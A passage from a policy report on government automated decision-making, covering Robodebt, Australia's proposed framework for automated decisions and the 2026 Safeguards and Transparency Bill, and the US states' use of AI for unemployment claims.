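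These rules bind federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance, so the rules would not have covered MiDAS and do not directly govern Nevada's appeals tool. States also have less federal money to spend on their own safeguards. The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net* describes states turning to AI to process claims and flag fraud as that funding shrinks.

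### Australia's unfinished framework

Robodebt failed because its averaging rule was unlawful, not because the government lacked authority to automate. Australia has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 2001. By 2024 the Attorney-General's Department had found 46 pieces of legislation that authorised automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review and published business rules, and a body to audit those decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. It was still considering the framework in August 2025, according to *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) from the Attorney-General's Department. In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again promised to develop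 a framework but gave no date.

Existing rules cover only part of the problem. A government policy has set mandatory requirements for agencies' use of AI since December 2025, but Chaney points out that it leaves out fixed-rule systems such as Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). This includes decisions about eligibility for benefits, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*. A general description might have alerted campaigners to Robodebt earlier, but it would not have told people how the department had calculated their debts.

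On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill that would cover both AI and simpler programs. The parliamentary tracker OPAX lists its main provisions in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would have to assess risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would generally prohibit automating decisions that require discretion. It would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman power to audit them. The tracker records no progress on the bill since its introduction.

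The ban on automating discretion directly addresses the jobseeker cancellations, but these were already unlawful and neither agency had noticed. The audits would have been more likely to find them. In Robodebt, individual explanations would have shown claimants that their income had been averaged, and an auditor with access to the legal advice could have challenged the averaging in 2015. The bill would have been less effective against officials determined to mislead the auditor.

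The government has moved in the other direction on disability support. Its 2026 bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. iTnews reported that Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before requesting such a power. Under the guidance, the law should also name an official who is responsible for the computer's decisions. This makes it clear who is accountable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks each decision, because one official will not have read a million of them.
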